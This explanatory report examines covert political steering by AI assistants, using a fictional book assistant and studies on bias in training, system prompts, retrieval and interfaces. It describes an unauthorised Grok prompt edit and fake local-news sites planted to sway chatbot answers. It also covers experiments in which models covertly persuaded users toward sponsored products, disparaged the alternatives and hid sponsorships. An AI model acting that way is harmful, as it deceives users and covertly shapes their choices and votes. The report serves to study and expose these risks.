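# Covert political steering by AI assistants through product recommendations and voting advice

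## What covert political steering is and how people use assistants to vote

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are two of the best known. People use them to choose books, plan meals, look for work and, lately, decide how to fill in their ballots. Covert political steering means deliberately shaping an assistant's answers to move users toward a party, candidate, policy or vote without telling them. The company that runs the assistant (its provider) might do this for its own reasons or for money. An outsider might also do it by planting material where the assistant looks for information.

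### The definition and its neighbours

A tilt in an assistant's answers counts as covert political steering when someone intends it, it favours a political side, it can affect a choice the user makes, and nobody tells the user about it.

Intention is the difficult part of defining covert steering. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how users react to manipulative chatbot replies, leaves it out. It defines "dark patterns" in language models as manipulative or deceptive strategies, "whether intentional or emergent", that steer people toward beliefs or decisions they might not otherwise adopt. The reason given is that training data, model design and deployment decisions are so opaque that an outsider often cannot tell whether the steering was planned. That makes sense in a study of what users notice, but it omits facts that matter to a regulator or a court,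 such as who paid and who knew. This report therefore calls a consistent political tilt that nobody chose "unintended lean". The distinction is hard to apply, since the answers alone will seldom prove that anyone meant them to tilt.

A political side can be a party, a candidate, a policy, or a yes or no vote on a ballot measure. Rafael Batista, who studies the societal effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, warned in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that a chatbot may select material that reinforces the user's existing leanings. This kind of flattery may be bad for both conservatives and liberals, but it isn't covert political steering because it would push them in opposite directions rather than favor a particular side.

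Steering also counts when it fails to change the user's decision. The answer only has to bear on something she is about to decide, including small decisions well before a vote, such as which book to read on a disputed subject or which candidate to look up first. Telling the user means saying, along with the answer, who wants the tilt, so a clause about "partner content" deep in the terms of service is not enough.

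Open persuasion differs from covert steering, even when AI companies pay for it. In February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic gave that sum to Public First, a group backing congressional candidates who want safety rules for AI. A rival group, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million on candidates who prefer lighter regulation. The two sides opposed each other in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress, which Alex Bores lost. Fortune (2026) reported that groups on Anthropic's side spent $19 million supporting Bores, while Leading the Future, which has ties to OpenAI's president, spent $8 million. Voters could see who was campaigning, and the money paid for advocacy rather than changes to chatbot answers.

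It is also not covert steering when the user picks the direction. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* describes Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles voter who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude refused at first. She then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options. Claude's answer leaned left, as she had asked, and advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, in the mayoral race.

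Factual error is also distinct from steering. Just before the November 2026 midterm elections, McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong as well as recommending candidates. A wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting, but it is steering only if someone arranged for the mistake to affect one side's supporters. An assistant can also steer using only true statements, by choosing which ones to include and which to put first. This is harder to catch because a fact-checker going through the answer line by line would find nothing to correct.

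### What an assistant consists of

An AI assistant has several components, and different people control them, so it is misleading to talk about "the AI" as a single thing that holds a view.

The model at the centre of an assistant is a very large set of numbers. A computer adjusts these numbers by training on huge amounts of text, until the model can continue whatever text it receives in a plausible and useful way. Developers then train it further by rewarding some kinds of reply over others. The assistant also has four other parts. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider places before the user's message, usually where the user can't see them. Retrieval is the step in which the assistant searches the web or a database and bases its answer on what it finds. Memory holds notes from earlier conversations, such as that the user rents her flat or usually votes Republican.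 The interface is what appears on the screen, including buttons, banners and product listings.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes most of these parts in Claude. During training, the company rewards the model for treating opposing political views with equal depth. It also instructs the model to do this in the system prompt for every conversation on Claude.ai, its consumer service. Because the model learned from a fixed body of text, it has no information about events after its "knowledge cutoff" unless it searches. When people ask about registration or polling places, the interface shows a banner that directs them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter service.

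Assistants often rely on retrieved sources to answer election questions. When Anthropic tested two of its models on more than 600 versions of questions about the 2026 midterms, the models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. Users can also add sources. Voter Choice, an independent service, offers a connector that lets Claude use the service's data on campaign money and votes in Congress when someone asks about a ballot.

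When a user asks an assistant about a ballot measure, the provider's software combines the system prompt, any stored notes about her and her question into one text and passes it to the model. If the model runs a search, the software adds the results to the text before the model writes its reply. The user sees her question and the reply, perhaps with some links, but she doesn't see the system prompt and can't tell which pages the search passed over. As Batista told NPR, AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources.

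### One assistant, four scenarios

Shelfmate is a fictional assistant that began as a book recommender and now also answers general questions. Rosa, a renter, asks it for a good book about housing. Two weeks later she uploads a photo of her ballot and asks it to explain Measure 4, which would cap yearly rent increases in her city. The Civic Party, also fictional, opposes the cap.

In the paid scenario, the Civic Party pays Shelfmate's provider to add an instruction to the system prompt to rank books sceptical of rent control first and to explain Measure 4's costs before its benefits. Rosa gets three sensible book recommendations and a calm summary of the measure, neither labelled as sponsored.

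In the owner scenario, no sponsor pays for the steering. Shelfmate's owner thinks the cap is a mistake and has an engineer add the same line, and people outside the company may never know. The motive is plausible because companies and executives in the industry already spend millions on particular races, but this open spending is not evidence that any of them has altered an assistant's answers.

In the planted scenario, the provider is innocent. A consultant working against Measure 4 publishes forty web pages disguised as neutral housing guides and book reviews, written so that Shelfmate's search will find them and its model can easily summarise them. In a milder, real example, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that campaign strategists have begun publishing more material online in formats that suit chatbots, such as bullet points. Most people would call this fair advertising if the campaign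 publishes under its own name. But if the assistant uses the campaign's page without naming the campaign, the result is borderline under the definition, because the campaign hid nothing but Rosa still does not learn whose argument she is reading.

The last scenario is unintended lean. Shelfmate opposes the cap although nobody wants it to, perhaps because the books and articles in its training text happened to oppose it, or because one side's material is easier to find. In the same Philadelphia Inquirer article, Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, cautioned that current tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. No one has to plan that. An unintended lean is not covert steering by the definition above, but it becomes covert steering, as in the owner scenario, if the provider measures the lean, sees whom it helps and keeps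 it for that reason.

Rosa could receive exactly the same answer in all four scenarios, but they differ in who acted, who paid and who knew. Rules about advertising, campaign finance and deception tend to depend on those facts.

### How many people ask

How much any of this matters depends partly on how many voters bring their questions to an assistant. The surveys suggest a sizeable minority.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, surveyed 2,499 British adults around the July 2024 general election. According to its paper *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had used one to look for information directly relevant to their vote. These figures imply that about two in five eligible voters used chatbots at all.

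American figures from 2026 fall in a similar range. The polling firm Change Research surveyed 1,892 people online between 5 and 10 May and weighted the results to match registered voters. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (CaucusAI, 2026) reports that 15% said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, including 21% of voters under 35 and 8% of those over 65, while 58% of all respondents said they were very unlikely to. CaucusAI argues that 15% could decide a close race, but the share was only 9% among voters undecided between the parties in the congressional elections, the group campaigns would most like to reach. The 15% figure may also miss people who see AI answers without seeking them out, since 62% of respondents planned to use Google Search, which displays AI-written summaries above some of its results.

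*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) measures actual use in October rather than the use people expected in May. It puts that use at 8% of US adults, most of whom had asked about candidates or issues. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October, according to the local news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). About half of American adults use chatbots, so this is roughly one chatbot user in six.

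Requests for voting advice appear rare in company records. Anthropic analysed 250,000 Claude conversations from a single week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published on 14 October. In the United States, 5.75% of conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. Requests to be told whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%. That last figure rests on very few conversations, since 0.01% of the sample would be about 25 even if every conversation had been American.

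But other data point the same way. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, from the newsletter Free Systems, uses a separate Anthropic dataset covering April and May 2026, which sorts conversations by their main topic. Politics accounts for about half a percent of US conversations, the same share as home furnishing, and 3% of those political conversations end in advice or a recommendation. That is about 0.015% of all US conversations, close to the October figure. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, examined 4.30 million publicly available conversations with several assistants from 2023 to 2025 and classed 3.9% as political. Zu's definition is broad enough to include a complaint to a government agency or a question about a benefit, so that figure should be compared with Anthropic's 5.75% rather than its 0.51%.

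### Why both sets of figures can be right

The surveys count people, while the company records count conversations. A reader of Free Systems pointed out in a comment that one user can start many conversations, so a share of conversations is a poor guide to the number of people involved.

A sixth of users can consult an assistant about an election while election conversations make up only about half a percent of the total, as a rough calculation shows. Zu cites OpenAI figures that by July 2025 ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. If a conversation averages five messages, which is a guess, each user has about five conversations a week, and 1,000 users would have roughly 50,000 over a ten-week campaign. If one in six of those users, the proportion in the Pew survey, asked about the election in exactly one conversation, that would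 make about 167 conversations, or 0.33% of the total. If each asked in two conversations, the share would be 0.67%. Anthropic's figure of 0.51% lies between these estimates.

By the same calculation, 0.01% of 50,000 conversations is five, so at most five of the thousand users would have asked outright for a voting recommendation. On this evidence, such requests are rare, and a provider or sponsor who wanted to steer voters would have far more opportunities in ordinary explanations of candidates and measures.

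A single week before mid-October misses the peak in political use. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the October share. People were also much more likely to want help weighing their options, or deciding, in judicial races and on ballot measures, where they have less other information. Free Systems had seen a smaller rise in the spring, when a state's primary raised the political share of its conversations by about 20%.

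The line between information and advice is also blurry in practice. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Robert Siebelink, a Californian facing 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot, asked Claude which of them best matched his values, and filled it in within half an hour. Rikki Powers, in Baltimore, asked only for bullet points on each candidate. He checked some of the links, then completed his ballot on the spot from the summary. A classifier could reasonably label his request as information, though the summary decided his vote as surely as a recommendation would have.

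Rosa's first question would not be included in any of these counts, because she asked for a book about housing, and the counts come from surveys on election information or tallies of conversations about voting. Real users, like Rosa, use the same assistant for voting and everyday tasks. Adam Johnson, the West Virginia voter whom NPR followed through an hours-long session on his ballot, also uses ChatGPT to plan meals and look for a job.

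## Where a political bias can enter an assistant

Anyone who wanted Shelfmate to argue against Measure 4 could alter the model's training, the system prompt, the pages the assistant retrieves, its memory of Rosa or the interface she sees. Deliberate political interference has been found in the system prompt and in retrieval. Training has also given models a political lean, though apparently by accident. Covert steering through memory or the interface is possible but has not yet been reported.

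### Training data and fine-tuning

A model can pick up a political bias from the text it first learns from, if one side's arguments are more common there. Researchers call a model that has only been through this stage a "base model". In the later stage, called "instruction tuning", developers reward some replies over others, and bias can come from the people who write and grade the example answers. A developer could also add a bias deliberately by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples.

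Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) compared the two stages in *Hidden Persuaders*, using models that are now outdated. During the 2024 presidential race, they had 18 instruction-tuned models choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump 100 times each, and 16 chose Biden every time. They then repeated the test on the base versions of three of those 16. Alibaba's Qwen still chose Biden every time, but Meta's Llama chose him 85 times and Mistral's Mixtral only 47.

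The votes alone are weak evidence that tuning changed the models' politics. All 15 of the base Llama's votes for Trump came when his name was first in the question, so they may reflect word order, and Mixtral's near-even split is about what chance would produce. The same team's second test is more convincing. It showed that the base models already leaned slightly towards Biden and that tuning made them lean more. The team asked the models about both men's policies on 45 topics and scored how positive the wording of each answer was, using a standard list of positive and negative words. On neutral questions, the gap in Biden's favour was 0.127 for the base models and 0.184 for the tuned ones. On questions about the policies' harms, it was 0.012 for the base models and 0.117 for the tuned ones.

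The tilt also affected which questions the models would answer. Potter and colleagues found that the 18 tuned models refused 35.6% of requests for the negative effects of Biden's policies, compared with 16.9% for Trump's. This lean appears unintended, since nothing in the results suggests that a developer wanted Biden to win, but the researchers could not tell which part of the tuning caused it.

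Researchers have also deliberately given models a political lean. Potter and colleagues describe how another group had earlier fine-tuned models on news and social media to make them partisan. Potter's group tried to reduce models' lean with representation engineering, a technique that adjusts a model's internal signals, and considered the results promising. The same technique could presumably be used to increase a lean.

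A general test could miss a deliberate bias if the bias is narrow enough. Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. The models looked moderate overall, but only because strongly partisan positions on separate topics cancelled out. A provider could bias its model on rent control alone and barely change the model's average position.

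The company that builds the model controls its training, and this often isn't the company whose name is on the app. A change made in training affects every product that uses the model, and sometimes affects answers on subjects that nobody thought to check. To reverse the change, the company has to train and test the model again, or return to an older version and lose the newer one's other improvements. The company's records may show which answers it rewarded, but nobody can find a political instruction by reading the numbers that make up the model. Outsiders could compare Llama before and after tuning because Meta had released both versions, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the base versions of their leading models.

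### The system prompt

Changing the system prompt is far quicker. An employee with the right access can add a line in minutes, and it then affects every new conversation. Deleting the line undoes the change just as fast. A company that builds an app on someone else's model usually writes its own system prompt, so Shelfmate's owner could bias the answers without the model's developer knowing. The edit will normally leave a dated entry in the company's software records, which users can't see.

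In May 2025 one such edit became public almost at once. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users publicly on Musk's social network, X. On 14 May it began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white farmers there are victims of a campaign of racial killing. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), one of the questions came from a baseball podcast that wanted a player's statistics. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that when another user asked Grok to confirm the pitcher Max Scherzer's salary, the reply turned to murder rates among white farmers and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer". The remarks stopped within a few hours, and many of the replies were deleted.

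xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on Thursday it posted an explanation, which Gizmodo quoted: at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on the 14th there had been "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in breach of the company's policies. xAI added that whoever did it had got round the usual review of prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported, and that it had reversed the edit and would add checks. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. The Decoder (2025) confirmed that the prompts had since appeared there.

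By xAI's account, somebody deliberately wrote a political instruction into a widely used assistant without telling its users. Who did it and why is unknown. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. According to The Decoder, the company had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident that February, so its controls were weak even if both explanations are true.

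People noticed the edit because it was clumsy. In the Scherzer reply, Grok called the claim "highly debated" and then described its supporters' arguments. Many readers would have taken this for a fair summary if the question had been about South African farms, but it looked absurd as an answer to a question about baseball. An instruction that applied only to relevant questions, like the one the Civic Party buys in Rosa's case, would not produce such an odd reply. Publishing the prompts makes such edits riskier, but outsiders still have to trust that the model receives the published text.

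### Retrieval and source ranking

No single person or company controls what an assistant finds when it searches. The provider chooses the search system and can promote or exclude sites. Site owners decide whether to let the assistant's software read their pages, and anyone can publish a page in the hope that the assistant finds it. A planted page affects only the answers to questions that lead the assistant to it, but it may be most of the available material on a city council race that hardly anyone has written about.

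Good sources are often missing from chatbot answers. Paywalled news articles may rank high in an ordinary web search but rarely appear in those answers, according to WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns*. Ballotpedia, a long-established election reference site, accidentally blocked ChatGPT until October 2026 because of faulty security settings.

*How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, a Washington Post investigation by Duncan and Schaul (2026), shows that a newcomer can become a frequent source for chatbots' voting advice. The Post asked chatbots from six companies for a voter guide to an address in each of about 3,100 counties. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief, a tiny site that relies on AI to gather its material, in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. The reporters found mistakes on the site, one of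 which Copilot repeated, but no political tilt. An owner who wanted to promote a candidate would have had the same reach. In a second round of tests, about a week after the Post told OpenAI about its findings, ChatGPT cited the site in only 4% of its answers, so a provider can demote a source quickly once somebody complains. In the same round, Claude began linking to the site often.

Consultants now sell campaigns "answer engine optimisation", which means arranging online material so that chatbots find and use it. Much of this is harmless or even helpful. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a Denver-area transit board whose race the chatbots didn't recognise as real. He got Ballotpedia to list it by arranging profiles for his opponents as well as himself.

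Other candidates try to get chatbots to recommend them. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes the case of Dustin Lloyd, who was running in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature. When asked whom to support, a chatbot initially recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, for her focus on small businesses. Lloyd added a page of questions and answers about himself to his campaign website, among other changes, and the chatbot then favoured him. Chatbots can answer the same question differently from one hour to the next, so a single before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that his changes caused the switch. Such an effect is plausible, though, because chatbots can pick up new web text quickly. Caucus AI, a firm that tracks chatbots' political answers, told the newspaper that new text on Wikipedia took about 12 minutes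 to appear in a chatbot's reply.

Accounts differ on how common this is. About six months before the midterms, NOTUS interviewed more than a dozen strategists, most of whom had given chatbots little thought. One exception was American Bridge 21st Century, a liberal group that has openly been reformatting its research on Republican candidates so that chatbots can find it. Some strategists suspected that other organisations were quietly doing similar work, but offered no proof.

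By October the sales pitches had become more ambitious. Reuters obtained a presentation written for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, and The Jerusalem Post carried the story as *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*. Visigent, a Texas firm, proposed publishing hundreds of policy pages in his favour, buying placements on sites that chatbots already cite, and adjusting the material until the chatbots' answers matched his platform. Minogue's campaign did not respond to Reuters, and there is no evidence that it bought the plan. If a campaign bought such a plan, voters could read chatbot answers based on paid placements without knowing it.

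Somebody has already disguised political promotion as local news, and ChatGPT has cited it. Less than two weeks before the midterms, Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported asking ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, credited him with the "Most detailed published affordability plan", and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon presents itself as a local news outlet, but all 16 of its stories are about McCann. It is one of 37 linked sites, which mostly promote Democrats. This is close to the planted scenario in Rosa's case.

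For its investigation, NPR asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google search 37 questions, once each. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers and Gemini in none, although Gemini declined to answer seven times. After OpenAI replied to NPR's findings, the reporters ran one query five more times, and ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time. ChatGPT did not always say that McCann's plan was the most detailed, so it can cite a page without repeating the page's argument.

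NPR tested races that the sites covered, so its result of 19 out of 37 doesn't measure election answers in general. The same caution applies to an audit by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. The audit found that leading chatbots cited partisan sites posing as local news nearly half the time on subjects those sites had covered, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026).

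The network left more traces than a system prompt would. Its pages were public, ChatGPT linked to them, and registration data showed that all but one of the 37 sites were registered within eight minutes on 15 September. That strongly suggests a single operator, but Huo couldn't identify who it was. The House Democrats' campaign arm denied involvement, and one of the promoted candidates said she did not know who ran the sites.

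Foreign governments have an obvious motive to do the same. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading AI tools, when tested on false claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites, repeated them 33% of the time. A 2026 audit of Claude alone found that it repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods 15% of the time. Chatbots may still be an improvement on search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that they failed less often than the first page of search results. All of these tests counted false claims, so they would miss steering that uses true ones.

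### Memory and personalisation

An assistant's memory would let someone steer each user with a different argument. If Shelfmate has noted that Rosa rents, it could tell her that landlords may put off repairs under a rent cap. It might tell a homeowner about the effect on property taxes instead. Both points could be true, and both favor a vote against the cap.

The provider decides what notes the assistant stores about each user and how it uses them, although some assistants let users read and delete their notes. A note changes the answers one person gets, while a rule about how to use notes can affect every user's answers in different ways. Deleting the note or the rule stops its effect on future answers. The evidence is scattered across private accounts, and a researcher who tests Shelfmate with a new account will have no history for it to act on.

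Advertisers in ChatGPT can already target particular people by uploading email addresses or phone numbers, and can also target topics of conversation, according to a 404 Media finding relayed by Bot Mutiny. This system places ads, and is not evidence that OpenAI adjusts ChatGPT's answers to suit the people or topics targeted. Answers can also vary between groups of users without anyone planning it. Jordan Haines, whose organisation Run for Something supports progressive candidates, told WTOP that the same election question in another language drew on different sources and got a different answer, though he had not yet worked out why.

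### Suggested questions and other interface features

Many assistants offer follow-up questions that the user can tap instead of typing. After explaining Measure 4, Shelfmate might offer Rosa "What would this cost the city?" or "How much could my rent go up without it?" The model could answer either question fairly, but the answers would give her different facts, and she may stop after the first.

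The provider's designers can change these features for everyone with a software update, then change them back the same day. Unless the company keeps a record of what it displayed, screenshots may be the only evidence, and they are hard to compare if the assistant writes new suggestions for each conversation.

The placement of warnings and links matters too. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) found that warnings about possible errors often appeared below hundreds of words of partly wrong information. ChatGPT and Claude link to a partner's voting information below many election answers. The link is a safeguard, but it also lets the provider influence where voters go next. Amazon paused Alexa's ability to make voter guides after the Post showed it the mistakes in them.

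## How product recommendations can carry a political preference

When Rosa asks Shelfmate for a good book about housing, it handles the request in roughly the same way as a request for a kettle. It finds some candidates, ranks them and writes a few sentences about each. A hidden preference can affect every step, and experiments with books and flights show that a commercial preference can strongly affect what assistants recommend and what people choose. The effects after the purchase are much less certain.

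### Selecting, ordering and describing

An assistant first has to decide which products to consider. According to a summary of OpenAI's account in the trade publication Search Engine Land, ChatGPT infers what matters to the user, keeps the products that fit and meet OpenAI's safety rules, and displays them in a row of pictures. Price takes priority if the user mentions a budget, but otherwise popularity or design may count for more. OpenAI adds that in its shopping research feature, the model reads retailers' own pages and avoids low-quality or spammy sites. According to OpenAI's help page, *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, the product results are not ads and partnerships do not influence them.

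A provider could hide a political preference in rules like these, though nothing suggests that these contain one. Someone has to decide what counts as low quality, and a provider could put a publisher it dislikes in that category. It could also have the model search for "problems with rent control" when the user typed "housing". The user wouldn't see the books that were left out, so they couldn't object to their exclusion.

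An assistant's choice of sources can also lean politically without anyone intending it. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), right-leaning outlets made up 1.2% of the news sources cited by Perplexity's models, 0.8% for Google's and 0.3% for OpenAI's. Left-leaning outlets made up 14.5% to 26.3%, and nearly all the rest were in the centre. The most cited outlets were overwhelmingly of high quality, so selecting for reliability may explain part of the gap. Whatever the reason, an assistant that recommended newspaper subscriptions from the same pool would hardly ever suggest a conservative paper.

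Once the assistant has a list, it has to decide what to put first, and that choice can depend heavily on how its instruction is worded. *Polarization by Default* (2026) audited language models that rank social media posts. With a neutral instruction, the models favoured posts by left-leaning authors by 0.144 on a scale where zero means no advantage. With an instruction to pick popular posts, the figure was almost exactly zero. This lean looks unintended, but a provider could choose between the two instructions for political reasons, and anyone who read the chosen instruction would see nothing political in it.

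A model can also rank items directly by their politics. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) gave models invented viewing histories with a consistent partisan slant, along with a set of videos on the same topic from across the political spectrum. The models moved videos that matched the history's slant towards the top. This suits viewers on both sides, but a provider who wanted to favour one side would need the same ability to recognise partisan items and move them up the list.

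An assistant differs most from a search engine in the last step, description. An online bookshop usually shows every customer the publisher's blurb, but Shelfmate writes new text for each user and can describe one book more warmly than another. It might call a book against rent control "a lively, clear-eyed account that suits your interest in city politics" and a book in favour of it "an academic history of tenant unions". Both descriptions could be accurate, but Rosa will probably choose the first book.

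### A chatbot that promotes books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how much such descriptions matter. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book, which the readers believed they would receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles. The researchers' software secretly designated a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore no better than the others on average, and a reader unaffected by the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

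About 400 people took part in each of five conditions. One group used an ordinary search page, with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other four groups talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each time the model searched the catalogue, it received five matching books, one of them sponsored, and showed them in a row the user could swipe through.

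The four chatbots differed in their instructions and in what users knew. The first put the sponsored book first but kept its original description. The second was instructed to persuade users to choose sponsored books. The third had the same instructions, but users got a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books. The fourth was instructed to persuade users without letting them notice.

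| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, active persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting the sponsored book first made little difference, either on a search page or in a chat. The large effect came from what the model wrote. The results were similar for all five models, so a sponsor would not need to find an unusually persuasive one.

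The chatbot was much less persuasive when it hid its attempts to persuade. Compared with the search page, open persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 38.8 percentage points, while concealed persuasion raised it by 18.3. A political sponsor would face the same trade-off between concealment and persuasiveness. Still, the concealed method had a large effect given that few people noticed it.

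Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had seen any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The 9.5% detection figure is the average accuracy score in the concealed condition. Each person's score is the proportion of the books they named that really were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scores zero. In that condition, 14.6% of people reported some bias, and they were right about the books roughly two-thirds of the time. The average is low mainly because most people did not notice any bias, not because they named the wrong books.

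The share of users choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. Given the size of the groups, the true effect could be anything from nothing to a reduction of about twelve points. Even with a twelve-point reduction, nearly half of the users would still have picked a sponsored book after an explicit warning. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the way the chatbot was arguing.

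To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, the researchers coded every book description for eleven tactics. Outright false praise was rare, appearing only 3 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the rest. Flattering claims that a reader could not check, such as vague references to critical acclaim, were much more common, with a gap of 43 percentage points. The models also tied sponsored books to the user's stated tastes and wrote an average of 67 more words about these books.

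But downplaying the alternatives was more closely associated with success than praise was. The models attached caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them flat descriptions 42 points more often. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of this unequal treatment. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't control when the models used each tactic, but it fits the other results. When the researchers told the models to hide their intent, the gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, and the models became less persuasive.

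So Rosa may need to worry most about how Shelfmate describes the book she didn't choose. If Shelfmate called a book in favour of rent control "thorough but rather dated", she would have no reason to think anybody had paid for the remark.

These results may not carry over to politics, because people are easier to steer when they care little about the outcome. After choosing a book, each participant could keep it or take one dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion produced real conviction, since people who had been steered valued their books as much as everyone else did. That is fair as a comparison between groups, but the books cost $7.40 on average and most people in every group preferred a dollar, so they can't have cared very much which book they got.

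Some voters are in that position, especially on an obscure ballot measure. Others have held a view on rent control for years and would recognise a book against it from the cover. The experiment didn't include a political test, so we can't tell from it how much smaller the effect would be for these voters. It also suggests that people resent being steered once they find out. When the researchers revealed the promotion and offered the dollar again, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions, meaning roughly one in seven of those who had kept it now gave it up. The share hardly changed among people who had used the search page.

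### How little instruction a model needs

The chatbots in the book experiment were told to persuade, but a hint may be enough. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as a booking assistant for a travel site that earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt suggested favouring those airlines but did not require it. Each model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the other.

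Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. The effect of the same line in a system prompt can therefore vary widely between products. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

The models also recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers whose messages suggested a well-paid job, but to only 48.6% of those who seemed poorer. This may be sensible, since richer travellers can better afford the fare, but it shows that a model can adjust its promotion to clues about the user. Remarks that reveal a user's income may also reveal something about their politics.

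In a second test, the customer had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor and asked to book. Every model brought up the sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and on average the models failed to mention the sponsorship in 65% of these cases. That omission may break American rules on deceptive advertising, although Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever described the sponsored flight more favorably than the one the customer wanted, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship either.

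Wu and colleagues also tried telling the models to serve only the customer. This helped with many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often did the opposite, recommending the sponsored flight in more than 90% of trials. A system prompt that puts the user first is therefore weak evidence that the assistant will do so. This means that reading published prompts, as xAI invited people to do after the Grok incident, is not a reliable way to rule out steering.

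Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight test on ten open models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, according to the language model the team used to classify the replies. Two alternative judges gave rates of 65% and 71% for the same replies, so the behaviour was common by all three measures, though the exact figure depends on the judge.

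The team then tested a short request that users could add to their message, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table before recommending one. This cut the rate from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open models and from 53.0% to zero on OpenAI's. The alternative judges produced nearly the same result, so this finding is more reliable than the baseline.

The paper's title credits only the table, but the request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. When Maier and colleagues left out the table and asked only for the cheapest flight with a suitable schedule, the rate fell almost as far, to 2.4%. They did not test a table without the price rule. The rule may well have caused most of the drop, and there is no similar rule for choosing political books. Rosa could ask Shelfmate for a table showing each book's author, publisher and position on rent control. That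 would probably help her, but she would still have to decide what makes one of the books the best.

A table also can't make up for a bad search. In the flight test, the model received the full list of flights in its input, but Shelfmate's table would contain only the books its search had returned.

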